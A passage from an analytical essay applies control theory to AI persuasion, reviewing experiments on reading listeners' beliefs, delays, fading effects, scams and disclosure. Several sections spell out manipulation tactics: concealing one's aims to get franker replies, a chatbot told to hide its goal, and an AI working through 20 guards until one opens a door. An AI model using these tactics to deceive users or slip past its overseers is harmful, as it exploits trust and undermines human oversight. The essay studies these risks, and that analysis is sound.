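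The experiment also shows how someone else in the conversation can affect the reading. In some conversations a second chatbot, Yuu, played a fellow listener. When Yuu gave in on the third turn, participants' ratings of their own acceptance jumped. But by the end, their attitudes had not changed significantly more than those of people who had talked to the persuader alone. The jump may partly have been a recovery, because Yuu's initial scepticism had held acceptance down. A persuader who saw only the third turn would have overestimated the effect of Yuu's agreement.

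### Simulated listeners move differently

Several projects that trained AI persuaders used language models as listeners, partly because a program can read a simulated listener's belief at any time. Moore and colleagues tested whether such listeners respond as people do. Their simplest listener was a language model instructed to reply as the participant and report its current agreement.

They also built a listener that keeps its beliefs separate from its words. For each statement, it stores the probabilities of up to four related beliefs, such as "constant scrolling shortens attention spans", and how each affects the probability of the statement. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into claims, and each claim makes the beliefs it addresses slightly more or less likely. Another language model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that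 the listener gives the belief about attention spans a 50 percent chance, and a fairly strong claim multiplies the odds by 1.4. The belief rises to 58 percent. If the statement is 66 percent likely when that belief is true and 34 percent likely otherwise, its probability rises from 50 to about 53 percent.

A language model scored how human each listener seemed, based on the conversations and belief ratings. Real people scored 80 out of 100, the listener with explicit beliefs 81, and the simple listener 65. The simple listener was also strangely easy to persuade. Moore and colleagues tried a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the statement, and on average it moved the simple listener more than GPT-5 did. On one proposition about internet censorship, GPT-5 left the listener's belief at 3 percent, while repetition raised it to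 92 percent.

A more direct test gave a less clear result. Moore and colleagues gave each simulated listener the starting beliefs of a real participant, then compared its final beliefs with those of people who had started from similar ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the listener with explicit beliefs and 0.145 for the simple one. Using one real person's final beliefs to predict another's gave an error of 0.151. So the evidence that simple listeners don't change their beliefs as people do comes mainly from the AI judge and from how those listeners responded to bare repetition. Moore and colleagues didn't try bare repetition on people, but it would be surprising if it persuaded them better than GPT-5.

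The choice of listener changed which persuader looked best. Of six persuaders, bare repetition came second with the simple listener and last with the listener that had explicit beliefs. A developer who trained a persuader against the simple listener could therefore end up rewarding it for nagging. The persuader's readings would be exact, but they would measure the simple listener rather than a real person.

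### Can software read belief from the words?

Real listeners don't supply ratings, so software would have to estimate their beliefs from what they write. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana tested two ways of doing this with a small Meta model. They asked the model whether the listener had been persuaded, and they also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, to detect signs of persuasion in the model's internal activity as it processed the conversation. They trained the probe on about 100 invented conversations in which the listener was persuaded and about 100 in which they weren't. They then applied both methods to the charity conversations, where they could compare the estimates with who had donated.

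Both methods worked best about halfway through, around the point where people usually said whether they would give. Before that, there were only greetings and small talk to go on. Both methods got worse toward the end, even though they had more text to use. After agreeing to donate, people discussed how to pay and said goodbye, which made the earlier "yes" harder to pick out.

Politeness can distort the probe's estimates. In one conversation, the estimated chance of persuasion dropped sharply when the listener firmly refused, saying that they chose their own charities, but rose again when the two wished each other a nice day. In another, a separate probe's estimate of agreeableness dropped when the listener asked a clarifying question, which may have been a sign of interest. A persuader relying on these estimates might mistake the goodbye for progress and back off after the question.

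The probe may also have had an easier task than a real persuader would. Most of the original conversations were successful, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had another AI write more unsuccessful ones, and the probe might partly have learned to tell AI writing from human writing. In a second set of conversations, written entirely by AI, the listeners usually stayed sceptical until the last turn or two and then decided. There, the probe separated successes from failures perfectly one turn before the end. Someone who built a detector from such conversations would expect the decisive moment to come much later than it did with people.

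*Change My View?* (2026) reviews other research on forecasting outcomes from conversations, including a 2024 benchmark on which small, well-tuned language models could outperform much larger ones. The benchmark checks calibration, for example whether events that a model rates 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Calibration would be valuable to a persuader even if the estimates were often wrong, because a filter has to weight each reading by its reliability.

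The persuader's own words are a poor guide to whether the listener has moved. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) classified the persuaders' strategies in all 1,017 charity conversations and found that the categories were weak predictors of who would donate, although attempts to induce guilt seemed to backfire.

### Reading the body

A listener's body might show reactions that their words conceal. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 people wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the participant had chosen. In two of the conversations, the chatbot also received the participant's average resting heart rate and pupil size, and how much each measure had varied during each turn. Participants learned of this only after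 the first two conversations.

People moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations (53 percent) with the body data and 12 of 46 (26 percent) without it. Wei and colleagues left out three conversations in which the participant started out neutral. People moved away from the chatbot's position six times in each condition. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, which chance alone would be unlikely to produce, though the true figure could be as low as 0.06 or as high as 1.07.

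The chatbot's instructions alone, without the data, might have made it more persuasive. When it received the data, it also received instructions to work out the participant's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its argument. In the other conversations, Wei and colleagues removed both the data and the instructions. If the data caused the difference, this would be the best evidence so far that a better reading of a person makes a persuader more effective.

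A preliminary test offers some evidence against that explanation. Four judges, who didn't know which replies came from which version, looked for signs that the chatbot had adapted to the person's emotions. They found such signs in 99.6 percent of judgments when the chatbot had both data and instructions, 15 percent when it had only instructions, and 3 percent when it had only data. The chatbot seems to have needed both the data and the instructions to adapt visibly. However, the judges rated individual replies, and nobody measured whether those replies changed anyone's mind.

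The experiment also had no condition with false signals. Researchers could have given the chatbot the same instructions but another participant's heart rate and pupil data. If people had moved just as often, the benefit would have come from giving the chatbot something to react to, whether or not the readings were accurate. This test is like sending Ben the messages that an AI wrote for Alice, except that it swaps the readings instead of the messages.

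The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data. On average, 68 percent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent without the data, and the conversations were slightly shorter. In much larger experiments, methods that used turns to draw out the listener's views tended to persuade less than direct argument. The chatbot may therefore have done better with the data simply because it asked less and asserted more.

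These signals also may not be able to steer an argument very precisely. A faster heartbeat may mean that the listener is excited, annoyed, or working hard to think of an answer. Wei and colleagues treat the signals as ambiguous context and don't claim that the chatbot recognized emotions correctly. A controller may be able to tell from such a reading that a remark had an effect, but not in which direction.

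People can find an argument persuasive without changing their minds. In the first two conversations, participants rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't, but these ratings don't measure whether they moved. One participant called the chatbot's points "quite valid" but didn't change their mind because they already felt strongly. A persuader who heard only the compliment would have wrongly concluded that this person had moved.

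After participants learned about the sensing, their ratings of persuasiveness fell, and the advantage from the data shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, a difference that could be due to chance. Their opinions still moved about as much as before. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but couldn't tell how. Disclosure may have made people judge the persuader more harshly without protecting them from it, but it always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot could also have lowered the ratings. The ratings dropped abruptly between the second and third conversations, which fits disclosure better than gradual tiredness but doesn't prove that disclosure was the cause. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to tell a random half of the participants about the sensing at the start.

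## How far and how fast can conversation move a person?

A persuader who could read a listener perfectly would still need something to say that moves the listener. Better feedback doesn't increase control authority, just as a better thermostat can't get more heat out of a furnace running at full power.

### When pushing harder stops helping

In the running example, the listener's agreement starts at 30 and the persuader wants it at 60. Each unit of push adds half a point, and a friend pulls the listener back by 3 points a turn. In the earlier calculations, the persuader could push as hard as the error required. If the strongest available remark is a push of 10, it adds 5 points and the friend removes 3, so agreement rises by 2 points a turn. The error then takes ten turns to fall from 30 to 10, whereas without the limit it was below 10 after three. If the strongest remark is a push of 5,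 it adds only 2.5 points, so the listener moves half a point further from the target every turn, however accurately the persuader reads them.

An action saturates when asking for more of it has no further effect. Saturation can also cause trouble after it ends if the controller keeps a running total of past errors, because the total keeps growing even though the action can't get any stronger. Suppose the friend then moves away and the listener comes to agree. The total is still so large that the persuader keeps arguing at full pressure with someone who already agrees. Engineers call this windup, and one way to prevent it is to freeze the total whenever the action is at its limit.

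Real persuasion seems to level off gradually. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert persuaders and found that persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of factual claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 12 claims per conversation to 37 added about 4.2 points. If the pattern continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

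Larger models are also modestly more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training with ten times more computing power adds 1.59 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also estimated that the best combination of model, instructions, training and personalization would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. A listener who began at 30 and moved 26.5 points would end at 56.5, just short of the persuader's target.

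That estimate describes the methods available in early 2025, and a better method could exceed it. Some theories of communication hold that people have hard psychological limits on how far anyone can persuade them, but these experiments don't show where such a limit would be.

### Acts that cost something

Someone can say in a survey that they now support a higher minimum wage without giving anything up. Persuading them to act against their own self-interest is harder. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that Awould not meaningfully outperform trained people at this task, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They argued that such tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning failures that no amount of skill can prevent because the outcome is partly random. In control terms, they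 think everyone has limited authority over such acts and trained people already use nearly all of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why existing tests don't settle the question. In one well-known evaluation of language models, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without persuasion.

The later donation experiment, in which AI raised about three times as much as professional canvassers, has the same weakness. At most £1 was at stake, and few people would say that giving it to Save the Children harms them. The result still weakens the reasoning behind the prediction, because the canvassers were evidently well below the limit of what conversation could achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that the AI raised more because it wrote more and faster. They accept that people are slow,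 but argue that speed rarely matters outside tasks such as chess. Speed apparently does matter in persuasion by text, though canvassers who used software to draft their messages might catch up.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested a slightly more demanding act. AI models talked to people in the UK about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Persuasive conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the next, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. The researchers consider these acts relatively undemanding, and they did not compare the AI models with human persuaders.

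Their more important finding is that changing opinions and getting people to act seem to be different problems. Instructions to supply facts about the issue were among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, where their effect was 16.2 points. The best instructions for getting signatures let the model choose among all the strategies during the conversation, and had an effect of 23.7 points. That was only 2.5 points better than the best single strategy, so adapting the strategy can't have added much.

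Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (0.05). Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but a second experiment with eight strategies also found no clear one. Opinions moved mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A guard reluctant to open a door for an AI would be in the first group, so the guard's opinions may shift without much change in what the guard does.

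The experiment closest to a confidence trick comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance-baiting scams. In these scams, criminals build an online relationship with a victim, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one AI, without knowing that either was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install an app. Volunteers complied with 46 percent of the AI's requests and 18 percent of the human partners' requests.

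With 22 people, those figures mean about ten installations against four, which is weak evidence of a general difference. The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle game. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training and none of a scammer's experience. Installing a harmless app isn't against anyone's interests, although a real scammer might ask for something that looks just as harmless.

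*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that their prediction is already proving false. It cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in debates. It also cites reports linking chatbots to several suicides and to a man's attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The debates were about opinions, so they don't test the prediction. The reported cases involve terrible harm, but they don't show how often such conversations end that way, how much the chatbot contributed, or whether a person would have had less influence.

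The prediction therefore remains untested. To test it, researchers would have to compare how well AI and trained persuaders can get people to do things that harm them, and no ethics board would allow that if the harm were serious. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from human performance looks weaker than it did in 2025, at least for text conversations.

### One person or many

A persuader can have a large average effect and still be unable to control any particular person. If the conversations discouraged nobody from signing, a rise of 19.7 percentage points means about one participant in five signed because of the conversation, while the other four would have made the same choice without it.

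Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 percent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after discussing it with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders. This is impressive for a conversation of about 15 minutes, but a persuader who needed to convert one particular opponent would still have failed slightly more often than not. Some of those who switched may also have started near the middle, where a small shift is enough to change sides.

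Whether these odds are good depends on how many people will do. Suppose an AI has a one-in-five chance of persuading any given guard to open a door. If it needs one particular guard, it will probably fail. If any of 20 guards would do, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one gives way is

1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 99 percent

The persuader only needs to find one guard who is easy to persuade before any of the other 19 reports it. It hasn't gained any control over the individual guards.

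Scammers rely on this kind of selection. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports, based on insiders' accounts, that workers use early conversations to learn about a target's job, income, family and investments, then drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. The scams can cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars, so long conversations can lead some people to act against their interests. But these successes don't show that the same methods would work on the people scammers drop.

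### Readings that arrive late

So far the persuader has always known the result of one remark before making the next. Suppose instead that every reading is d turns old. Each push then removes a fraction kg of an error that may no longer exist:

next error = current error − kg × (error d turns ago)

With kg = 1 and a delay of one turn, the first push still brings the listener from 30 to 60. But the persuader's latest reading is still 30, so a second push of the same size takes the listener to 90. Two turns later the persuader starts to correct the overshoot, and also does this twice, which takes the listener back to 30. The error runs 30, 0, −30, −30, 0, 30 and then repeats forever.

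The table uses the milder setting from the running example, kg = 0.5, without the drift.

| Delay in turns | Stable if kg is below | Error at the start and after each turn, with kg = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 30, 15, 7.5, 3.8, 1.9, 0.9, 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 30, 15, 0, −7.5, −7.5, −3.8, 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 30, 15, 0, −15, −22.5, −22.5, −15 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 30, 15, 0, −15, −30, −37.5, −37.5 |

The swings die away slowly when the delay is two turns and grow when it is three. The listener and the persuader's rule are the same in every row.

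The limits follow from asking when the error would swing forever at a constant size. Treat the swing as a point going around a circle, advancing by an angle θ each turn. Geometry makes the change from one turn to the next 2 sin(θ/2) times the size of the swing. The correction is kg times the size of the swing, so at the limit kg = 2 sin(θ/2). The correction must also come at the right moment. The change runs 90° + θ/2 ahead of the current error, while a correction based on the old error runs 180° − dθ ahead. These are equal when θ = 180°/(2d + 1), which gives

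largest stable kg = 2 sin(90°/(2d + 1))

This is 2 sin 90° = 2 with no delay, 2 sin 30° = 1 with a delay of one turn, and 2 sin 18° ≈ 0.62 with a delay of two turns.

Long delays arise in conversation because people think things over, consult others and act later. A customer may need a week to absorb an argument and discuss it at home. A salesperson who phones every day during that week faces a delay of seven turns, so each call should remove no more than about a fifth of the apparent reluctance. A salesperson who pushes harder may hear no sign of trouble until the calls take effect together.

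The persuader could avoid this by waiting for each result before trying again, but that takes time. The alternative is a method called the Smith predictor, in which the controller subtracts the expected effect of pushes whose results haven't arrived yet. If its estimate of the gain is exact, it makes one push and then stops. If the estimate is 1 when the gain is really 0.5, a delay of one turn produces errors of 30, 15, 15, 7.5 and 7.5, which shrink slowly but don't overshoot. Delay therefore makes it more useful to know how this listener responds, which weakens the case that a persuader doesn't need to predict the individual.

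Sometimes the measurement comes too late to use. A campaigner who talks to a voter three weeks before an election may adjust to what the voter says, so the conversation itself can be closed-loop. The attempt to influence the vote is still open-loop, because the campaigner never sees the result in time to correct it.

### What remains afterwards

The listener's views also keep changing after the conversation ends. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the 2025 experiments a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

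The experiments with expert persuaders had a much longer follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

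The two follow-ups suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. About 14 percent of the AI's effect remained after ten months, whereas a steady loss of 60 percent a month would have left almost nothing. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues, and the true effect after ten months could be as low as 0.4 points.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found no such decay over two weeks. Its index of how far moral judgments moved in the chatbot's direction rose from 0.087 straight after the conversation to 0.158 at the follow-up. But the index also rose in the neutral comparison condition, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the difference between the conditions changed little, from about 0.11 to 0.13. Only about 50 people took part, and the later difference was barely significant, so the effect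 may well have shrunk or grown.

Fading matters less if the persuader can talk to the person again. Suppose that each conversation adds 10 points and that 40 percent of any gain survives a month. With one conversation a month, the total gain just after each conversation approaches 16.7 points. With one a week, it approaches 52 points over several months, about five times the gain from a single conversation. These totals assume that the tenth conversation adds as much as the first. If later conversations mostly repeat the same arguments, each might only restore the original 10 points, and the total would never exceed 10.

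### Weeks of contact

Long-term experiments on this question are only beginning. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each completed four weekly conversations with one AI model on one topic, such as climate change, and reported after each conversation how far their opinion had changed. The data could show whether later conversations add to the effect of earlier ones, but the study had no comparison group of people who didn't discuss their topic with an AI. The models were also instructed to point out fallacies and stay on topic, which is different from trying to bring someone to a chosen view.

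Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some talked to a chatbot that was given summaries of their earlier conversations, some to one that was given a profile from a long questionnaire, and the rest to one that was given no information about them. In all three groups, people grew to feel closer to the chatbot, rated it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice.

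Personalization did little to speed this up. After the first session, people with a personalized chatbot were less willing to take its advice than the others. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know you too soon may be off-putting, but that can't fully explain the result, because the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day. They also note that its instructions about personalizing may have been responsible. People whose chatbot was personalized from a questionnaire had largely caught up by the fifth day.

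None of these chatbots was trying to persuade anyone of anything in particular, so the experiment doesn't measure how far they could have moved people. It does suggest that contact with a chatbot could change the feedback loop. People who take more of a chatbot's advice have a higher plant gain. Participants also disclosed more about themselves as the days went on, which would give a persuader better readings. And people in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. If they also asked these people for advice less often, a persuader would face fewer outside influences. But there was no group without a chatbot, and five days of discussing difficult relationships might have had some of these effects by itself.

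### Attempts that end the conversation

A thermostat can make thousands of mistakes and keep correcting them, but a persuader can't correct any more mistakes once the listener leaves the conversation. This makes experimenting risky for a persuader who doesn't yet know what works.

In the earlier example, 5 of the 100 arguments would convince the listener, and a failed argument did no harm. Now suppose that each failed argument carries some risk that the listener ends contact for good. The table compares a persuader who has seven turns with one who can try every argument. The shortlist contains 20 arguments, 4 of which would work.

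| What the persuader knows | Risk per failed argument | Success within 7 turns | Success with no limit on turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing about which arguments work | none | 31% | 100% |
| nothing about which arguments work | 1% | 30% | 86% |
| nothing about which arguments work | 10% | 23% | 36% |
| a shortlist based on other people | 10% | 69% | 75% |

Unlimited time helps a persuader enormously when mistakes are harmless, but much less when they are dangerous. At a 10 percent risk, a persuader with seven turns and a shortlist does nearly twice as well as one with unlimited turns and no shortlist.

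The scam operations seem to reflect this. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports that low-level workers handle the weeks or months of friendly conversation, then pass the victim to senior specialists, who ask for the money. Insiders said that a mistake at that stage could waste all the earlier work. The operations can tolerate losing many targets early on, when they have put little work into each.

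People drop out of a series of conversations even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Of the 2,644 people who registered for Carrillo and colleagues' study, 814 finished all four conversations. Akbulut and colleagues lost just under 10 percent of participants between the first session and the fifth, but they paid $20 an hour plus a bonus for finishing. People who use a chatbot because they enjoy it might stay longer than either group, though perhaps not if the chatbot keeps returning to a subject they dislike.

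An AI companion or assistant with months of access could keep its experiments small, since a slight change in emphasis would hardly make anyone leave. But small effects are hard to detect. If a remark moves someone by 1 point and each measurement has 15 points of noise, the AI would need about 1,800 before-and-after comparisons for the average effect to be twice its standard error. At 20 comparisons a day, this would take three months, during which the person's views would change for many other reasons. A company whose assistant talks to a million people could collect as many comparisons in minutes, but it would learn what works on people in general rather than on a particular person.

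## What changes when the person knows they are being steered?

Unlike a room controlled by a thermostat, a person may behave differently once they realize that a persuader is steering them. They can hide what they think, pretend to agree, look for flaws in every argument, decide in advance what they will refuse, or leave. Some people move away from a position because someone is pressing them toward it, which psychologists call reactance. This reverses the sign of the gain, so the persuader's continued corrections increase the error.

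### Pretending to agree

In the running example, the persuader wants to raise agreement from 30 to 60. Suppose the listener has guessed this and wants to go home. After the first push, they say the proposal now sounds more good than bad, which the persuader reads as 60. The measured error is now zero, so the loop stops, but the listener's actual agreement is still 30.

A polite listener also misled the persuader in an earlier example, but politeness is easier to correct for. The polite listener's belief rose by 2 points for every 5-point rise in the persuader's reading. A persuader who had learned this from other people could aim for a reading of 100, which would bring belief to 58. The same correction fails with someone who is pretending, because if the persuader keeps arguing after the listener says 60, the listener will notice that 60 isn't enough and say 100.

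A listener can also pretend to disagree. A customer who has already decided to buy a car may act doubtful because the salesperson responds to doubt by lowering the price. The salesperson is still running a feedback loop, but the customer now chooses what feedback to give in order to get a lower price.

A robust controller can cope with any disturbance, such as wind, within a stated limit. Unlike wind, a person who knows they are being steered can study the controller. If they do, control becomes what economists call a game, in which each side's best move depends on what the other is likely to do.

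### How much a self-interested reply can reveal

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information can pass between two people in such a game. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message about it. The receiver then acts, which affects them both. Economists call the message cheap talk if lying carries no penalty. In persuasion, the listener is the sender, because only they know how reluctant they are, and the persuader is the receiver.

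Suppose a listener's reluctance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The persuader wants to push exactly as hard as the reluctance requires, while the listener would prefer a push 10 points weaker. Listeners can't be expected to keep reporting their reluctance honestly. If the persuader believed their reports, every listener would understate it by 10 points. The persuader would learn to add 10, listeners would start subtracting 20, and so on.

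A vaguer message can last because nobody gains by lying. Listeners below 70 say "I'm fairly open" and those above it say "I'm very reluctant". The persuader answers "fairly open" with a push of 35, the average of everything from 0 to 70, and "very reluctant" with a push of 85. A listener at exactly 70 would like a push of 60, which is 25 points from either, so both messages suit them equally. Everyone below 70 does better by saying "fairly open", and everyone above it does better by saying "very reluctant".

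If the two sides differed by only 2 points, the listener could credibly express up to five levels of reluctance, but at a difference of 25 points or more, the reply would reveal nothing. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that replies can carry more information when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

Real listeners don't calculate like this, and many tell the truth out of habit, so their replies probably reveal more than the model predicts. But in the model, a persuader has a reason to hide their aims besides avoiding resistance, because how honestly a listener replies depends on what they believe the persuader wants. Someone who thinks they are talking to a neutral adviser will describe their doubts in detail, so a persuader who hides their aims gets more accurate feedback than an open one would.

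### Responses that change once someone exploits them

A persuader who relies on knowledge of people in general has a related problem, which economists call the Lucas critique. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) starts from the observation that wages and prices rise faster when the economy is booming. Permanent inflation wouldn't produce a permanent boom, however, because once people expect inflation they plan for it, and the old relationship no longer holds. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) explains that policymakers can't rely on a relationship estimated from past data to persist once they adopt a policy that exploits it.

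Sales techniques can lose their effect in the same way. "This offer ends tonight" works on customers who believe it, but those who have seen ten such offers expect another. RaCaS, the program that steered people between two squares, relied on their liking for patterns, and participants who knew this might have ignored the pattern. An AI persuader may have learned from people who didn't suspect it was trying to persuade them. If people come to expect persuasion, some of what it learned will no longer apply.

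We can't tell from the critique how large or fast such changes will be, and economists have disputed how much it explains even about inflation. Feedback can also help a persuader notice that a familiar technique has stopped working, as long as the replies are honest.

### People as controllers

In the psychologist William Powers's perceptual control theory, the person is the controller rather than the thing controlled, and acts to keep what they perceive close to what they want. IAPCT's *Objections to PCT Answered*, an archive of messages that Powers and his supporters exchanged in the early 1990s, uses the tracking task that Kennaway tried, with a drifting cursor and a target. People can just as well hold the cursor a fixed distance to one side of the target, so the setpoint comes from the person, not the screen. Powers also describes a version that shows people the exact size of the disturbance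 but hides the cursor. Even after much practice, their errors were about ten times larger than when they saw the cursor but not the disturbance.

The theory makes a prediction about persuasion. Suppose someone wants to keep a quantity at its present level, and opposes each unit of change with G units of effort. A push of d then produces a change of

change = d − G × change, so change = d/(1 + G)

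When G = 9, a push of 30 moves the quantity by only 3 points because the person's opposition cancels the other 27. Doubling the push to 60 moves the quantity by 6 points and doubles the opposition to 54. If the person doesn't monitor the quantity, G is zero and a push of 30 meets no opposition, so it moves the quantity by 30 points.

The conflict gets worse if both sides keep adding effort while they are dissatisfied. In the table, the persuader wants agreement at 60 and the listener wants to stay at 30. Each turn, each side adds half of its remaining error to its current effort.

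| Turn | Persuader's pressure | Listener's resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 45 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 45 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 45 |

Agreement looks settled at 45, but both efforts grow by 7.5 every turn until one side reaches its limit or the listener leaves.

A persuader could avoid this conflict by using what the person already controls. In the cursor task, the hand mirrors the disturbance, so an experimenter could choose a disturbance that makes the hand trace almost any path while the person notices only that the cursor stays in place. A salesperson does something similar by telling a safety-conscious customer that their old car is dangerous. The customer's own concern for safety then motivates them to act, but the salesperson has to know about that concern first.

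*Social influence and external feedback control in humans* (Weiß, Gollwitzer and Hewig, 2023) uses a similar model to classify kinds of influence by the part of the target's loop that they affect. Strong arguments affect the target's goal, coercion affects how the target selects an action, and violence affects the action itself. The paper is an opinion article with no new experiment, and both reviewers approved it with reservations.

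Perceptual control theory has had little influence on mainstream psychology, even by its supporters' account. Critics object that feedback is too slow to explain many movements, and that animals can still move a limb after losing sensation in it. Powers replied that the fastest loops through the spinal cord take only about 10 milliseconds, and that the theory predicts movement without feedback will be exaggerated and unstable, not absent. These replies concern muscles, and it is a big step to apply them to opinions. People don't always defend their opinions. In one experiment, nearly half of those who opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. The theory could explain this by saying they weren't controlling that opinion, but unless someone can find out beforehand what a person is controlling, the theory can fit any result.

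### Telling people about the persuader

Experiments on disclosure test whether awareness protects people, and the answer seems to depend on what they become aware of.

Learning that an AI wrote a message makes little difference to how much it persuades. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments moved people by 9.7 points on average, and the labels had no significant effect on attitudes, judgments of accuracy or willingness to share. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8, so the experiment rules out a large effect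 on topics like these. They deliberately chose topics on which few people have firm views.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared the effect of telling people that they were talking to an AI with the effect of also telling them its aim. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that used the fact-heavy instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points without any notice and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points when people saw the label along with the chatbot's aim and part of its actual instructions, including the order to conceal its goal.

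The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98 to 99 percent knew they had talked to an AI. People who had read the instructions reported more counter-arguing, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They weren't significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice, so leaving early can't explain the result.

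This is a serious problem for the feedback view. The chatbot received every reply and had instructions to anticipate misconceptions and respond to what people wrote, yet it lost about half its effect. However, it had no information about what participants had read, and its instructions were to keep to one strategy. Some of the loss may also be in what people reported rather than what they believed, because people who know that a chatbot is meant to change their mind may not like to admit that it has. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which AI had been unusually persuasive. They disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so we can't tell which of these disclosures mattered.

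Awareness of a motive can also make people resist accurate arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view over three rounds. Some participants had first read that its training data favored the party they opposed. The strongest warning, which included a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party, reduced persuasion by 28 percent (the true figure is probably between 16 and 40). The share of people who completely abandoned the belief fell from 34 to 22 percent. People who saw this warning wrote more and argued more, but weren't noticeably more dismissive.

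Warnings did much less in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. With a search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2 percent did. When the researchers warned chatbot users about the promotion and labelled the books "Sponsored", 55.5 percent still chose one. That drop could be due to chance, and even the largest plausible reduction, about 12 percentage points, is well short of half the chatbot's 39-point effect.

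One possible reason is that people choosing a book have no earlier opinion to defend, which would fit Powers's theory. They may also not mind that someone paid to promote a book if it looks good. The warning also revealed less than the chatbot's actual instructions would have.

Salvi and colleagues also found that a chatbot persuaded fewer people when it was instructed to conceal its intent. It got 40.7 percent of people to choose a sponsored book, about 20 percentage points less than the chatbot without that instruction. Fifteen percent of its users reported noticing any bias, compared with 22 percent for the other, more forceful chatbot. A persuader who wants to stay unnoticed may therefore have to push less hard.

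| What people learned | Effect on belief or choice | Effect on trust or judgment of the persuader |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message (Gallegos and colleagues) | none detected | no detectable effect on judged accuracy |
| The chatbot is an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | none detected | no detectable change in warmth |
| The chatbot's aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | persuasion halved | 5 points colder; more manipulative |
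| ChatGPT favors the other party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | persuasion down 28% | rated less persuasive; slightly less trust in AI generally |
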